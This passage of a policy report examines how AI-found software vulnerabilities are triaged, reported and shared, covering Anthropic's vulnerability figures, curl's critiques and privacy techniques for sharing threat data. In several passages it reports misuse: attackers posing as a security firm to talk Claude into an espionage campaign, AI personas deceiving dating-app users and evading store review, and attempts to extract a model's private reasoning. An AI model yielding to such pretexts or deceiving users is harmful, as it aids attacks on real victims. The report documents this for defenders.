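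The evidence on usefulness is thin. The inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback and heard from ten, all private organisations. They found the service useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to reply. An earlier review, covering 2019 and 2020, found the information "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

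Participants told CISA that the difficulty of picking out what mattered to their sector bothered them more than the volume of information. A hospital's firewall may have room for only a limited number of indicators, and if a feed doesn't separate threats to hospitals from threats to banks, the hospital must sort them itself. CISA has since added a score to each item so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones.

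The service costs about $1 million a month to run, and DHS OIG doesn't say how many attacks it prevented. A smaller, classified exchange sent 2,315 items to a few infrastructure operators in 2023. CISA stopped classified sharing the next year because it decided that the technology and staff costs outweighed any likely successes.

### Bugs found and harm prevented

The evidence that AI finds bugs is much stronger. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with the help of Mythos Preview, and rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One bug that Mozilla described publicly was 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team judged the false alarm rate to be better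 than that of human testers.

These counts don't translate directly into attacks prevented. Mozilla points out that one serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker must get through several layers of protection. Mozilla doesn't normally build exploits to test whether a bug would work in a real attack, since its engineers' time is better spent finding and fixing more bugs.

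Both companies were also mainly examining software they control, so their results are weak evidence for the value of passing findings to others. The clearest case of prevented harm among the early Glasswing results has the same limitation, because the partner bank that stopped a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer with Mythos Preview's help was using the model itself.

Mozilla offers one good example of findings shared between organisations. In February, before Glasswing began, Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of Firefox bugs. Mozilla fixed them, then built its own harness and used it to find many more, first with a publicly available model and later with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's reports helped prompt Mozilla to develop a lasting ability to find bugs itself. However, few recipients have engineers like Mozilla's, and nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented.

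To measure what outside organisations gain from shared intelligence, researchers would have to compare organisations that received a warning with similar ones that didn't. Comparing members of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) with non-members would be misleading, because members probably have more security staff to begin with. Researchers could run a fairer test by sending a mitigation to some hospitals a few days before others and recording how quickly each group became safe, but this would deliberately leave some hospitals exposed for longer.

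## Checking that a finding is real and serious

A warning about a flaw that doesn't exist wastes time at every organisation that receives it, and an exaggerated warning delays more urgent repairs. Triage should prevent both, but most of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models have flagged in open-source software have not yet been triaged.

### Triage step by step

Suppose the bank's engineer receives a report from an AI model that Calread accepts a false title length. The engineer first tries to reproduce the flaw by giving the current version of Calread an invitation with a false title length and checking whether it writes past the end of its memory. If nothing happens, the model may have misread the code or missed a safety check elsewhere. Reproducing the flaw filters out these errors and gives the maintainer a test to run after the repair.

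The engineer then checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw and gain anything from it. If every email program rejected false lengths before passing invitations to Calread, the bug would be real but no stranger could use it. The engineer also has to know what the software is documented to do. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes three reported flaws in curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations, that turned out to be limitations its documentation already explained.

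Searching the project's bug tracker, the CVE catalogue and the newest code filters out duplicates and flaws that are already fixed. The engineer should repeat the search just before sending the report, because other people are scanning the same code. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that Anthropic reported well after AISLE, which also scans code with AI, had found it and supplied a fix. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, according to Garrity's count for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

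The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. The rating depends on what an attacker could gain and how hard the attack would be. Rating rarely rules out a flaw, but it keeps minor flaws from delaying work on serious ones. For example, curl's maintainers learned on 15 September of a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a victim's computer. But the victim would have to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to that server, and the computer's memory would have to be laid out in a particular way. The most likely result was a crash, so the team rated the flaw high rather than critical, Stenberg explains. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks in response.

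Writing the report is also a check, because anyone who can't explain the flaw and the harm it does in a short paragraph hasn't understood it yet. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wants each report to open with such a paragraph, written by a person. The report should also include the earliest affected version, a script that triggers the flaw and a patch. The patch can be imperfect, since one that does 80% of the job still saves the maintainer work.

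Someone with several findings should also ask how the maintainer wants to receive them. Calread's volunteer could deal with one report in an evening but, if there were forty, might want only the two most serious first. Once they agree on a pace, the person reporting can hold back findings that would otherwise sit unread.

### Anthropic's figures for November 2026

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do much of this work on open-source findings. The firms reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write the report. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. The table shows the figures from the 2 November version, with rates added in the last column.

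| Stage | Findings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| Total reported | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
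| Known to be patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

The 37,966 candidates are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that Claude produced, counted before anyone had checked whether they were real. The firms had reviewed about one in six and rejected 367, a pass rate of 94.2%. That rate may not hold for the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic prioritises flaws that look critical or high severity rather than choosing at random.

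Anthropic's queue of unreviewed candidate vulnerabilities is growing. In early October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November there were almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at the pace of the first two months. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day while its models added about 91 candidates a day. At 21 reports a day, reporting the remaining candidates would take more than four years even if no more were added. Many candidates won't deserve a report, but someone has to review them to find out which ones do.

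Anthropic says it has not yet passed on many confirmed flaws because of limited capacity, though some of the 4,147 that were not passed on after review are probably duplicates.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic calls the 94.2% its true positive rate, but a true positive here isn't necessarily a new flaw that a maintainer would agree is worth fixing. Anthropic also counts real bugs that someone had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which maintainers are unlikely to repair because, for example, the faulty code rarely runs or the project never promised to guard against that kind of attack.

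Anthropic's reason is that the firms can say whether they reproduced a bug, but Anthropic learns whether a maintainer will fix it only after the maintainer has read the report. It admits that the firms sometimes make mistakes and considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although patches come much later.

A small trial shows how much the definition of a true positive can matter. Before launching OSS Scanner, a service that sends AI findings to maintainers without human review, Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 findings from an early version in 48 projects, all rated high or critical. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true positive rate is 99% if the duplicates count and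 88% if they don't, and the lower figure will matter more to a maintainer who has to read the duplicates.

The 94.2% figure also covers only findings that the firms reviewed. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received came directly from Anthropic without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Its disclosure policy says that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports, but there are now many exceptions.

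In its November update, Anthropic lowered its October totals for findings reported, findings reported directly and findings acknowledged. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings were duplicates of the company's other findings, so it stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn. The total reported after outside review did not fall, so most of the duplicates had probably been reported directly, with no outside firm to catch them.

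### The curl and VulnCheck reviews

The best-known challenge to Anthropic's accuracy came from the curl project. In May, Stenberg received a Mythos analysis of about 178,000 lines of curl's code, which somebody with access to the model had run for the project. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others were documented limitations, and the last was an ordinary bug.

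One in five is far below 94.2%, but five findings are too few to estimate a rate, and curl is an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year, and the easy flaws were gone. The same analysis also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg still concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since earlier tools had led to more fixes. The scan certainly did not find every flaw. A later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* credits to a community effort that followed the Mythos finding.

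Garrity thought curl's experience matched Anthropic's public ledger, which lists a digital fingerprint for each finding. In September the ledger held 245 withdrawn findings and two duplicates but only 202 fixed ones, so Garrity doubted the true positive rate, which was then 91.4%. This comparison is weak because a withdrawal does not necessarily mean a false finding. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new one. The low number of fixes could just as easily come from busy maintainers. However, the November correction showed that Garrity was right to suspect duplicates. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard gave 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202, and suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger without enough human review.

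Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Of every 100 such findings, Claude would mark about 40 as urgent that the maintainers thought could wait.

The outside firms' severity ratings are closer to Claude's. In Anthropic's November figures, which cover 1,868 findings, the two ratings match exactly for 88.0%. They disagree mainly over the top grade. Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them. When high and critical are combined, the shares are nearly equal, at 76.6% of findings for Claude and 75.5% for the firms.

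In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and that only 62.4% of them kept a high or critical rating. In the November comparison, 96% did. Claude may have improved, but the November comparison includes only findings on the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports the worst flaws first, so many findings that the firms downgraded were probably never added to the ledger.

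Anthropic attributes the disagreement to many projects having their own rules for rating severity, which Claude doesn't see when it rates a finding. Garrity suspects that Claude is also given generic instructions when it needs ones written by a severity expert. This is hard to tell because Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS metrics, the standard answers about an attack's difficulty and effects that analysts use to calculate a severity score.

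Maintainers aren't neutral judges either, since a low rating spares them urgent work. Stenberg says he intends to reject more claimed vulnerabilities that hurt no real users. But maintainers know best how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide to which flaws to fix first. Anthropic generally defers to maintainers when it disagrees with them about a rating, unless there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

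### Maintainer overload

For years, most AI-written vulnerability reports were wrong. curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg called the decision "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". Since then, the quality of reports has improved a great deal. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, received Mythos-based scans of two of them and found the results specific and well reasoned, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. It was also receiving a growing number of AI-written reports from people who had simply pointed a model at some code.

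Better reports have not reduced maintainers' work. Stenberg wrote in the autumn that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded. Many of the new reports describe unexpected behaviour that a model triggered by combining options in ways nobody is likely to use. Filtering out false reports doesn't reduce this work, because maintainers can't ignore minor reports that describe real vulnerabilities. If they did, somebody else would issue the CVE identifier through the system's appeals process.

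Patch rates show that maintainers are struggling to keep up with reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays figures showing that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6.1%) by 22 May. By November the rate had doubled to 12.4%, which is still low. Many of the November reports were recent, but that can't fully explain the low rate. Even if all 629 patches made by then had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower, since some of those reports were duplicates and some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

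Anthropic has said that a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

Besides pacing its reports, Anthropic attaches candidate patches where it can. A patch gives the maintainer a draft to work from, but the maintainer still has to check that it doesn't break something else, as some AI-written patches did at Cloudflare. The $35 million in Claude credits that Anthropic set aside in August can pay for drafting patches and sorting reports, but can't pay volunteers for their time.

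curl has found its own way to share the load. Since 26 October it has asked people to submit suspected flaws of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. Only high and critical ones stay private. Attackers can read the public reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

The policy makes the severity rating more important, because a serious flaw rated too low could become public before there is a fix. Stenberg considers this unlikely, since people who report flaws almost never understate them, but AI models sometimes do. Of the 438 findings that Claude rated low or medium in Anthropic's comparison, the outside firms raised 38 to high or critical.

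### OSS Scanner and the cost of waiting

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, takes the opposite approach to careful pacing by leaving all the checking to maintainers. They can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which should reduce the disagreements that Garrity found. They can also pause the reports or leave. Unreviewed findings have no compulsory disclosure deadline, though one may apply if Anthropic later validates them.

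Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track for established, widely used projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That excludes most of the projects with the worst backlogs. The reports can be very good for a well-staffed team. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov particularly values a working exploit because an engineer can run it to verify the flaw immediately. Before the launch, an Anthropic researcher used the scanner to find the high-severity curl flaw.

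Even a project that wants reports can receive many at once. In *A gold ceremony to remember*, Stenberg recounts that the service's first email to curl, on 5 November, listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The scanner rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg was fairly relaxed about the reports, since curl had asked for the scan and other people with AI tools would probably have reported the same flaws separately.

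Whether outside review is worth the wait depends mainly on how many reports are wrong. Suppose a volunteer receives 100 unreviewed reports and needs two hours to dismiss each false one. If 94 are valid, dismissing the false ones takes 12 hours. If only 20 are valid, the proportion in curl's first Mythos scan, it takes 160 hours, which could be most of a year's spare time. Outside review would save the volunteer those hours, but it would also delay every valid report.

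While a report sits in a queue, an attacker may find the flaw, or other researchers may report it too, leaving the maintainer to deal with duplicates. The 18 findings that maintainers patched before hearing from Anthropic show that others do find the same flaws first.

For projects with paid security staff, unreviewed reports are probably better if they include a working exploit, because the remaining check is quick. A lone volunteer is better off with a few reviewed reports of serious flaws. In both cases, human reviewers would do more good by judging reachability and severity than by confirming that a bug exists, because the firms' verdicts on that point already match the models' most of the time.

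A warning to other users of the software needs more checking than a report to its maintainer. OpenSSL's engineers, for example, can run the reported exploit and dismiss the report if it fails. A hospital without security staff can't test a warning, so it has to either trust it or ignore it, and may start ignoring all warnings after a few false alarms.

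## Removing identities and dangerous detail

A warning can expose the organisation that sends it. If a bank tells others that Calread has a flaw, they may guess that the bank runs Calread and is not yet protected. So the sender usually removes some information before sharing the warning, but this may leave recipients without something they need.

Victims of an attack may also need protection. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers had Claude map one victim's internal network and identify its most valuable systems. Anyone who obtained the full record of that attack could use it to help repeat the attack.

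Model logs can also contain data about people who had nothing to do with an attack. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, fed their own users' conversations into Claude to produce training data. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, and some included working login details. Most of these people probably did not know that Anthropic had received their data. A developer would have to remove it before sharing these logs, and privacy law may also require this.

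### Removing names

Deleting names is the simplest precaution, but it often fails because other details still identify the person or organisation. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gives an example. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees released medical records that it believed were anonymous, covering about 135,000 employees and their families. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and compared it with the records. Six voters shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's postcode area, so Sweeney could identify his medical records.

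A security report can fail in the same way. Suppose a hospital removes its name from a report but leaves in the make of its scanners and the date they stopped working. Anyone who read about the breakdown in a local newspaper could identify the hospital.

Replacing a name with a code keeps the data more useful than deleting the name. DShield, a service that collects firewall logs from volunteers, labels all of a contributor's entries with the same random code. Researchers can then follow the attacks on one victim over time, but anyone who recognises the victim in one entry can identify it in all the others. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2014) points out that cleaning data before sharing it makes it less useful and still leaves it open to this kind of identification.

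An organisation can also send its report to an intermediary, such as an ISAC, which passes it on without the sender's name and relays any questions from recipients. However, the intermediary sees everything. CANARIE, which runs a network for Canadian universities and research bodies, collects readable network logs from 106 participating institutions to look for attacks that hit several of them at once. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) argues that CANARIE receives far more than it needs and that institutions are reluctant to hand over complete logs. A central collection is also a target for theft, as HackerOne's bug reports apparently were.

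### k-anonymity and the partner bank

Generalising means replacing a precise detail with a vaguer one, such as a full birth date with a year. Sweeney's k-anonymity measures whether a table has been generalised enough. Details such as postcode, birth date and sex, which could identify someone when combined with outside information, make up the table's quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of these details in it appears in at least k rows. A stranger who knows all of these details about a person can then narrow the search to no fewer than k rows.

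Sweeney illustrates this with a table of eleven patients and k = 2. The table gives only the year of birth and leaves off the last digit of the postcode, so each patient has the same identifying details as at least one other. But two of the rows describe black women born in 1965 who live in the same area and have hypertension. Someone who knows that a neighbour is one of the two learns her diagnosis without working out which row is hers.

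The method also depends on knowing what outsiders can look up, which is hard in a small group when only some members have been publicly named. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had helped to stop the $1.5 million fraud at "one of our Glasswing partner banks", and that the criminal had broken into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. When the programme began, Anthropic named the launch partners but not the rest of the roughly 50 members, and it did not say how many were banks.

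The bank's anonymity depends on how many partners were banks, and that number is missing. An outsider with no other information would have twelve candidates if twelve partners were banks, but only two if two were. The other partners don't help to hide it, because the word "bank" rules them out. The programme's later growth doesn't help either, because a bank that joined in June can't be the one Anthropic described in May.

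Other people's statements can shrink the group further. In an invented example, a programme has eight partner banks, and its developer mentions a large business payment stopped at one of them.

| What an outsider knows | Banks that still fit |
|---|---|
| The fraud was at a partner bank | 8 |
| Two of the eight serve only private customers | 6 |
| Two more have said they use the model only to scan code | 4 |
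| One more has denied that the fraud happened there | 3 |

The developer published only the first fact and the type of payment. The rest came from the banks, which were free to talk about their own work, as Glasswing's partners have been since May. Each bank that rules itself out makes the one that stays silent easier to identify. Outsiders who know only some of the members may also pick the wrong bank from those they know. The generalisation hid nothing from the customer or the criminal, who both know which bank it was.

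A bank may not mind people learning that it stopped a fraud. But a phrase that narrows the source to eight banks would be much riskier in a report of an unpatched flaw, since a criminal could try all eight.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes victims in similarly general terms, with mixed results. "An airline" could be any of hundreds, but the report also describes a North African government technology authority that lost more than 300,000 national identity records. North Africa has only about half a dozen countries, so that description probably fits very few organisations. The size of the theft helps defenders judge how serious the attack was, but it also helps outsiders identify the victim.

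One publisher can also reveal what another has removed. Sweeney gives the example of the US Departments of Defense and Energy, which sometimes declassify different parts of the same joint project, so that a reader with both versions can reconstruct the original. Companies that describe the same attacks, as Microsoft and Anthropic both did with the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, run a similar risk if they choose their omissions separately.

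### Publishing only totals

Anthropic's May update on its partners' findings gave mostly totals, with a few examples. Totals hide individual organisations better than vague descriptions do, but a reader can still expose one by subtracting an earlier total from a later one. For example, if a developer reports 900 unpatched flaws across five energy partners and 1,300 across six a month later, the new partner has about 400, assuming little has changed at the first five.

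Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the total. The publisher chooses the noise so that any published result r is almost as likely without a particular organisation as with it:

Pr[result is r, with the organisation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result is r, without it]

The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy and requires more noise. At ε = 1, including the organisation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

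The noise added for differential privacy has to be large enough to hide the largest contribution any one company could make. If one energy company could have up to 500 flaws, a standard method at ε = 1 would make the total wrong by 500 on average. That is about 38% of a total of 1,300, but only 0.5% of a total of 100,000. Differential privacy therefore suits large surveys much better than a programme with six energy companies.

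*Exploring the Integration of Differential Privacy in Cybersecurity Analytics* (2026) finds that many proposed threat intelligence systems do not properly justify how they balance privacy against usefulness. It recommends using differential privacy alongside other protections because it cannot replace them.

### Anthropic's ledger

A developer can also withhold details now and release them later, but outsiders then have to trust its account of what it knew earlier. For example, it could raise a flaw's severity rating after seeing the damage, or rewrite a mistaken report.

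Anthropic (2026) uses a commitment hash, a published digital fingerprint of a secret report that lets anyone check later that the report is unchanged. For each finding, Anthropic prepares a document that includes the project, the type of bug, its location in the code, when Claude found it, how severe Claude and the outside firm thought it was, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. The document includes a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept file that demonstrates the flaw, but not the file itself, so Anthropic can later publish the document without releasing the file.

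Anthropic then puts the document through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a string of 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to write a second text that produces the same string. The same text always gives the same string, but any change, even an extra space, gives a completely different one, so Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and removes the spaces between them.

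A short document would be less safe. If it contained only a project's name and a severity rating, an attacker could calculate the fingerprint of every likely combination and look for a match. The long description and technical details make this guessing infeasible.

The public ledger shows more about each finding as it moves towards publication.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The commitment hash and the commitment date |
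| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of bug and the finding's identifier, which links to a page with the document |

The ledger labels findings in the middle stage "disclosed", although the public still can't see which project is affected.

To check a finding, a reader downloads the document, runs it through any SHA-3-512 program and compares the result with the hash on the ledger. If they match, the document is the one Anthropic committed to. If the outside firm has changed its severity rating since then, the finding's page shows the new rating beside the sealed one.

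A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw exists, because Anthropic could seal a mistaken report and its hash would still match. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw to find out whether it's real.

The ledger also doesn't prove that Anthropic has listed everything. It covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which leaves out most unreviewed candidates. If Anthropic left an embarrassing finding off the ledger, outsiders couldn't tell. Withdrawn entries stay on the ledger, so Anthropic can't quietly delete a commitment. But an entry withdrawn before publication shows only its hash and dates, not what was in it.

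The dates are also weaker evidence than they look because, according to Anthropic's dashboard, the commitment date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. A reader who wants independent proof has to keep an old copy of the ledger. If a hash appears in a copy saved in September, Anthropic must have had the document by then.

### Comparing attackers' addresses in private

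Suppose two firms each keep a list of internet addresses that seem to have attacked them. An address on both lists is more likely to belong to a real attacker than to a badly configured computer, so the firms want to know which addresses are on both. But neither wants to show the other its whole list, which may include customers who set off a false alarm.

Two firms that want to find the IP addresses their lists share, without disclosing the others, need private set intersection, a method that reveals only the items two lists have in common. Exchanging ordinary hashes wouldn't hide the other addresses, because there are only about 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses and a computer can quickly hash all of them and look up the matches.

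In one simple version, Firm A chooses a secret number a and Firm B chooses a secret number b. The firms then follow these steps, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can easily undo a power:

1. Firm A turns each address x into a number H(x), raises it to the power a, and sends the results to Firm B.
2. Firm B raises each of them to the power b and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own addresses, each raised to the power b.
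3. Firm A raises Firm B's numbers to the power a and looks for matches.

The order of the powers makes no difference, so an address on both lists produces the same final number, H(x)^ab. If Firm A has 200 addresses, Firm B has 300 and they share 40, Firm A learns which 40 they share and how many addresses Firm B has. Firm A can't read Firm B's other 260 addresses because it doesn't know b. Firm B learns only that Firm A has 200 addresses, until Firm A tells it about the matches.

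Freudiger and colleagues tested how useful such limited sharing could be. They used two months of DShield logs, with about 2 billion entries, and kept the 188,522 contributors who reported often enough. In each of 100 trials, they picked 100 contributors at random and let the 50 most promising of the 4,950 possible pairs share data. Each contributor then used a week of logs to predict which addresses would attack it the next day.

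Firms did best when they chose partners by the number of attackers they had in common, which they can count privately. With these partners, they correctly predicted 105% more attacks on average than they had alone, compared with 37% to 58% more when partners were chosen in other ways. Sharing only the records of common attackers worked almost as well as sharing everything, so the firms would have gained little by giving up more privacy. The cryptography took only about 0.4 seconds to compare two lists of 200 addresses.

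Only the contributors who found partners, about 19%, saw these gains. The researchers counted correct predictions but not false alarms, so sharing may also have put more innocent addresses on the lists. Most DShield contributors are individuals or small organisations, whose attackers may differ from those of a large bank.

Arpaci and colleagues extended the idea to many organisations at once. In their system, a central collector can detect only that some address appears on at least three lists, and the institutions that listed it can then identify it. The institutions share a secret key that turns each address into a curve through the origin, y = c₁x + c₂x², and each institution sends the collector one point on that curve. Any two points fit some curve of this form, so the collector can infer nothing from two points. If three points from different institutions fit the same curve, they almost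 certainly came from the same address.

The researchers tested this on a week of logs from 54 Canadian institutions, running it once for each hour of data. On average, 33 institutions took part in each run, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The collector's calculation took an average of 170 seconds and never more than 438, on a server with 80 processor cores. An earlier method would have needed days. The calculation is fast enough for hourly use, but the trial did not measure how many attacks the institutions stopped as a result.

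Both studies assume participants enter their real lists. A dishonest firm could add addresses it has never seen, such as those of a rival's customers, and find out whether they appear in the rival's logs. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that stronger versions of the method can't prevent this either.

The method also works only on exact matches. It suits addresses and file fingerprints, but it can't compare two descriptions of a software flaw. It also won't link attacks by someone who uses a new address for each victim.

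### The cost of missing detail

The Calread flaw shows what recipients lose as a warning becomes vaguer.

| Warning before the patch is ready | What an administrator can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full report with an exploit | Test the systems and write a filter | A working attack |
| "Calread has a serious flaw. Turn off automatic reading of invitations" | Turn it off | Which library to examine |
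| "An open-source calendar library has a serious flaw" | Very little | A short list of libraries to examine |
| "A widely used component has a serious flaw" | Nothing | Almost nothing |

The third warning is probably the worst of the four, because an attacker with a capable AI model could scan every well-known calendar library, but an administrator could hardly turn them all off. The second warning is best for most recipients because it gives them a way to protect themselves without explaining the attack, though the maintainer needs the full report.

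Anthropic's November 2025 misuse report was relatively vague. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic identified the targets only by type, such as chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and published no indicators. It said it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate.

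Security specialists complained that they couldn't use Anthropic's paper on an AI-powered hacking campaign. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that Anthropic hadn't given defenders "a single IOC" (indicator of compromise). According to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that existing security tools could already detect the techniques described. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them publicly.

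Klein's answer helps the organisations with agreements, but a hospital without one got nothing to search for. Outside researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's conclusions. SC Media noted that the report didn't explain how Anthropic had traced the attack to China. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons, including overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and the attackers' working hours, but said others had to stay private.

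Public indicators might not have helped much in this case. The attackers relied mostly on free tools that legitimate security testers also use, so searching for those tools would have produced false alarms. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for details that would have stayed useful for longer: the prompts, code samples, where the model had failed and how often people had to step in. Information about failures and human involvement would have helped defenders a lot and attackers fairly little. The prompts are more dangerous, since the attackers had used them to persuade Claude to take part. Anthropic explained that the attackers had posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, but didn't publish the wording.

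The September 2026 report gives defenders much more detail, including internet addresses, website names, Telegram group numbers and the names of malware. Anthropic also explains some of what it left out. In one case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic published the studio's web domains, a server address and the technical names of two apps. It also described how the apps got past app store checks, for example with a feature that switched on only while a store was reviewing them. But it left the apps' publisher accounts out of the public report and shared them directly with Apple and Google.

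Leaving out the publisher accounts probably did the public very little harm, because only Apple and Google could remove the apps from their stores, and users could still recognise many of the apps from the brand names Anthropic listed. Anthropic was more guarded about attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning to train other models. One company had tried over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique, and a few had worked. Anthropic published only a small sample of the techniques it had seen. Other AI developers might have used a fuller list to test their own models, but they could still receive one privately.

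## Choosing recipients and setting rules for passing findings on

Anthropic could easily choose who should receive the dating apps' publisher accounts. A partner bank that finds a flaw in widely used software may have thousands of possible recipients, and under the May terms the bank decides which of them to tell.

### Deciding who may have a finding

Suppose the bank has told Calread's maintainer about the flaw. Two days later, the security chief of a regional hospital emails to ask for the report after hearing a rumour about Calread.

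The bank first has to check whether the email is genuine. An attacker could have written it, or broken into the chief's real account, so confirmation by email would prove nothing. The engineer can instead phone the hospital on a number from a public directory, or ask someone who already knows both organisations.

The hospital needs the warning only if it runs a program that uses Calread, but many organisations don't know which libraries are inside the software they buy. If it runs one, it needs only the part of the warning it can act on, which is the instruction to turn off the automatic reading of invitations.

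Sometimes the obvious recipient of a finding can't or won't act on it. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes seven flaws that the security company runZero disclosed in FatFs, a file-handling library used in security cameras, drones and industrial controllers. The library's maintainer did not respond, so each manufacturer has to write its own patch, and whoever finds a flaw has to contact all of them. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation set up a shared response team called Akrites, partly to give critical open-source projects one standard disclosure process. Its roughly 20 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

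The bank should also ask where the report will end up. If the hospital files it in a help-desk system that dozens of outside contractors can read, the bank has in effect sent it to all of them. Some recipients also have a legal duty to pass information on. A public hospital may have to answer freedom of information requests, and a company that sells software in China must report flaws in its products to the government there. A promise of secrecy doesn't cancel that duty, so the bank should find out about it before sending anything.

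Few engineers have time for these checks in an emergency. An ISAC can do some of them in advance.

### How ISACs admit members and hide senders

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, is open to banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers. Its *Operating Rules* require staff to vet and approve an organisation before its account becomes active. Security contractors can also join but must sign a separate agreement that includes the same rules. REN-ISAC, the centre for universities and research bodies, describes itself as a private community of trusted representatives, and its membership guide also places obligations on sponsors.

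Vetting of this kind establishes who a member is and which sector it belongs to, but not necessarily how carefully it stores reports or whether anyone there can use them.

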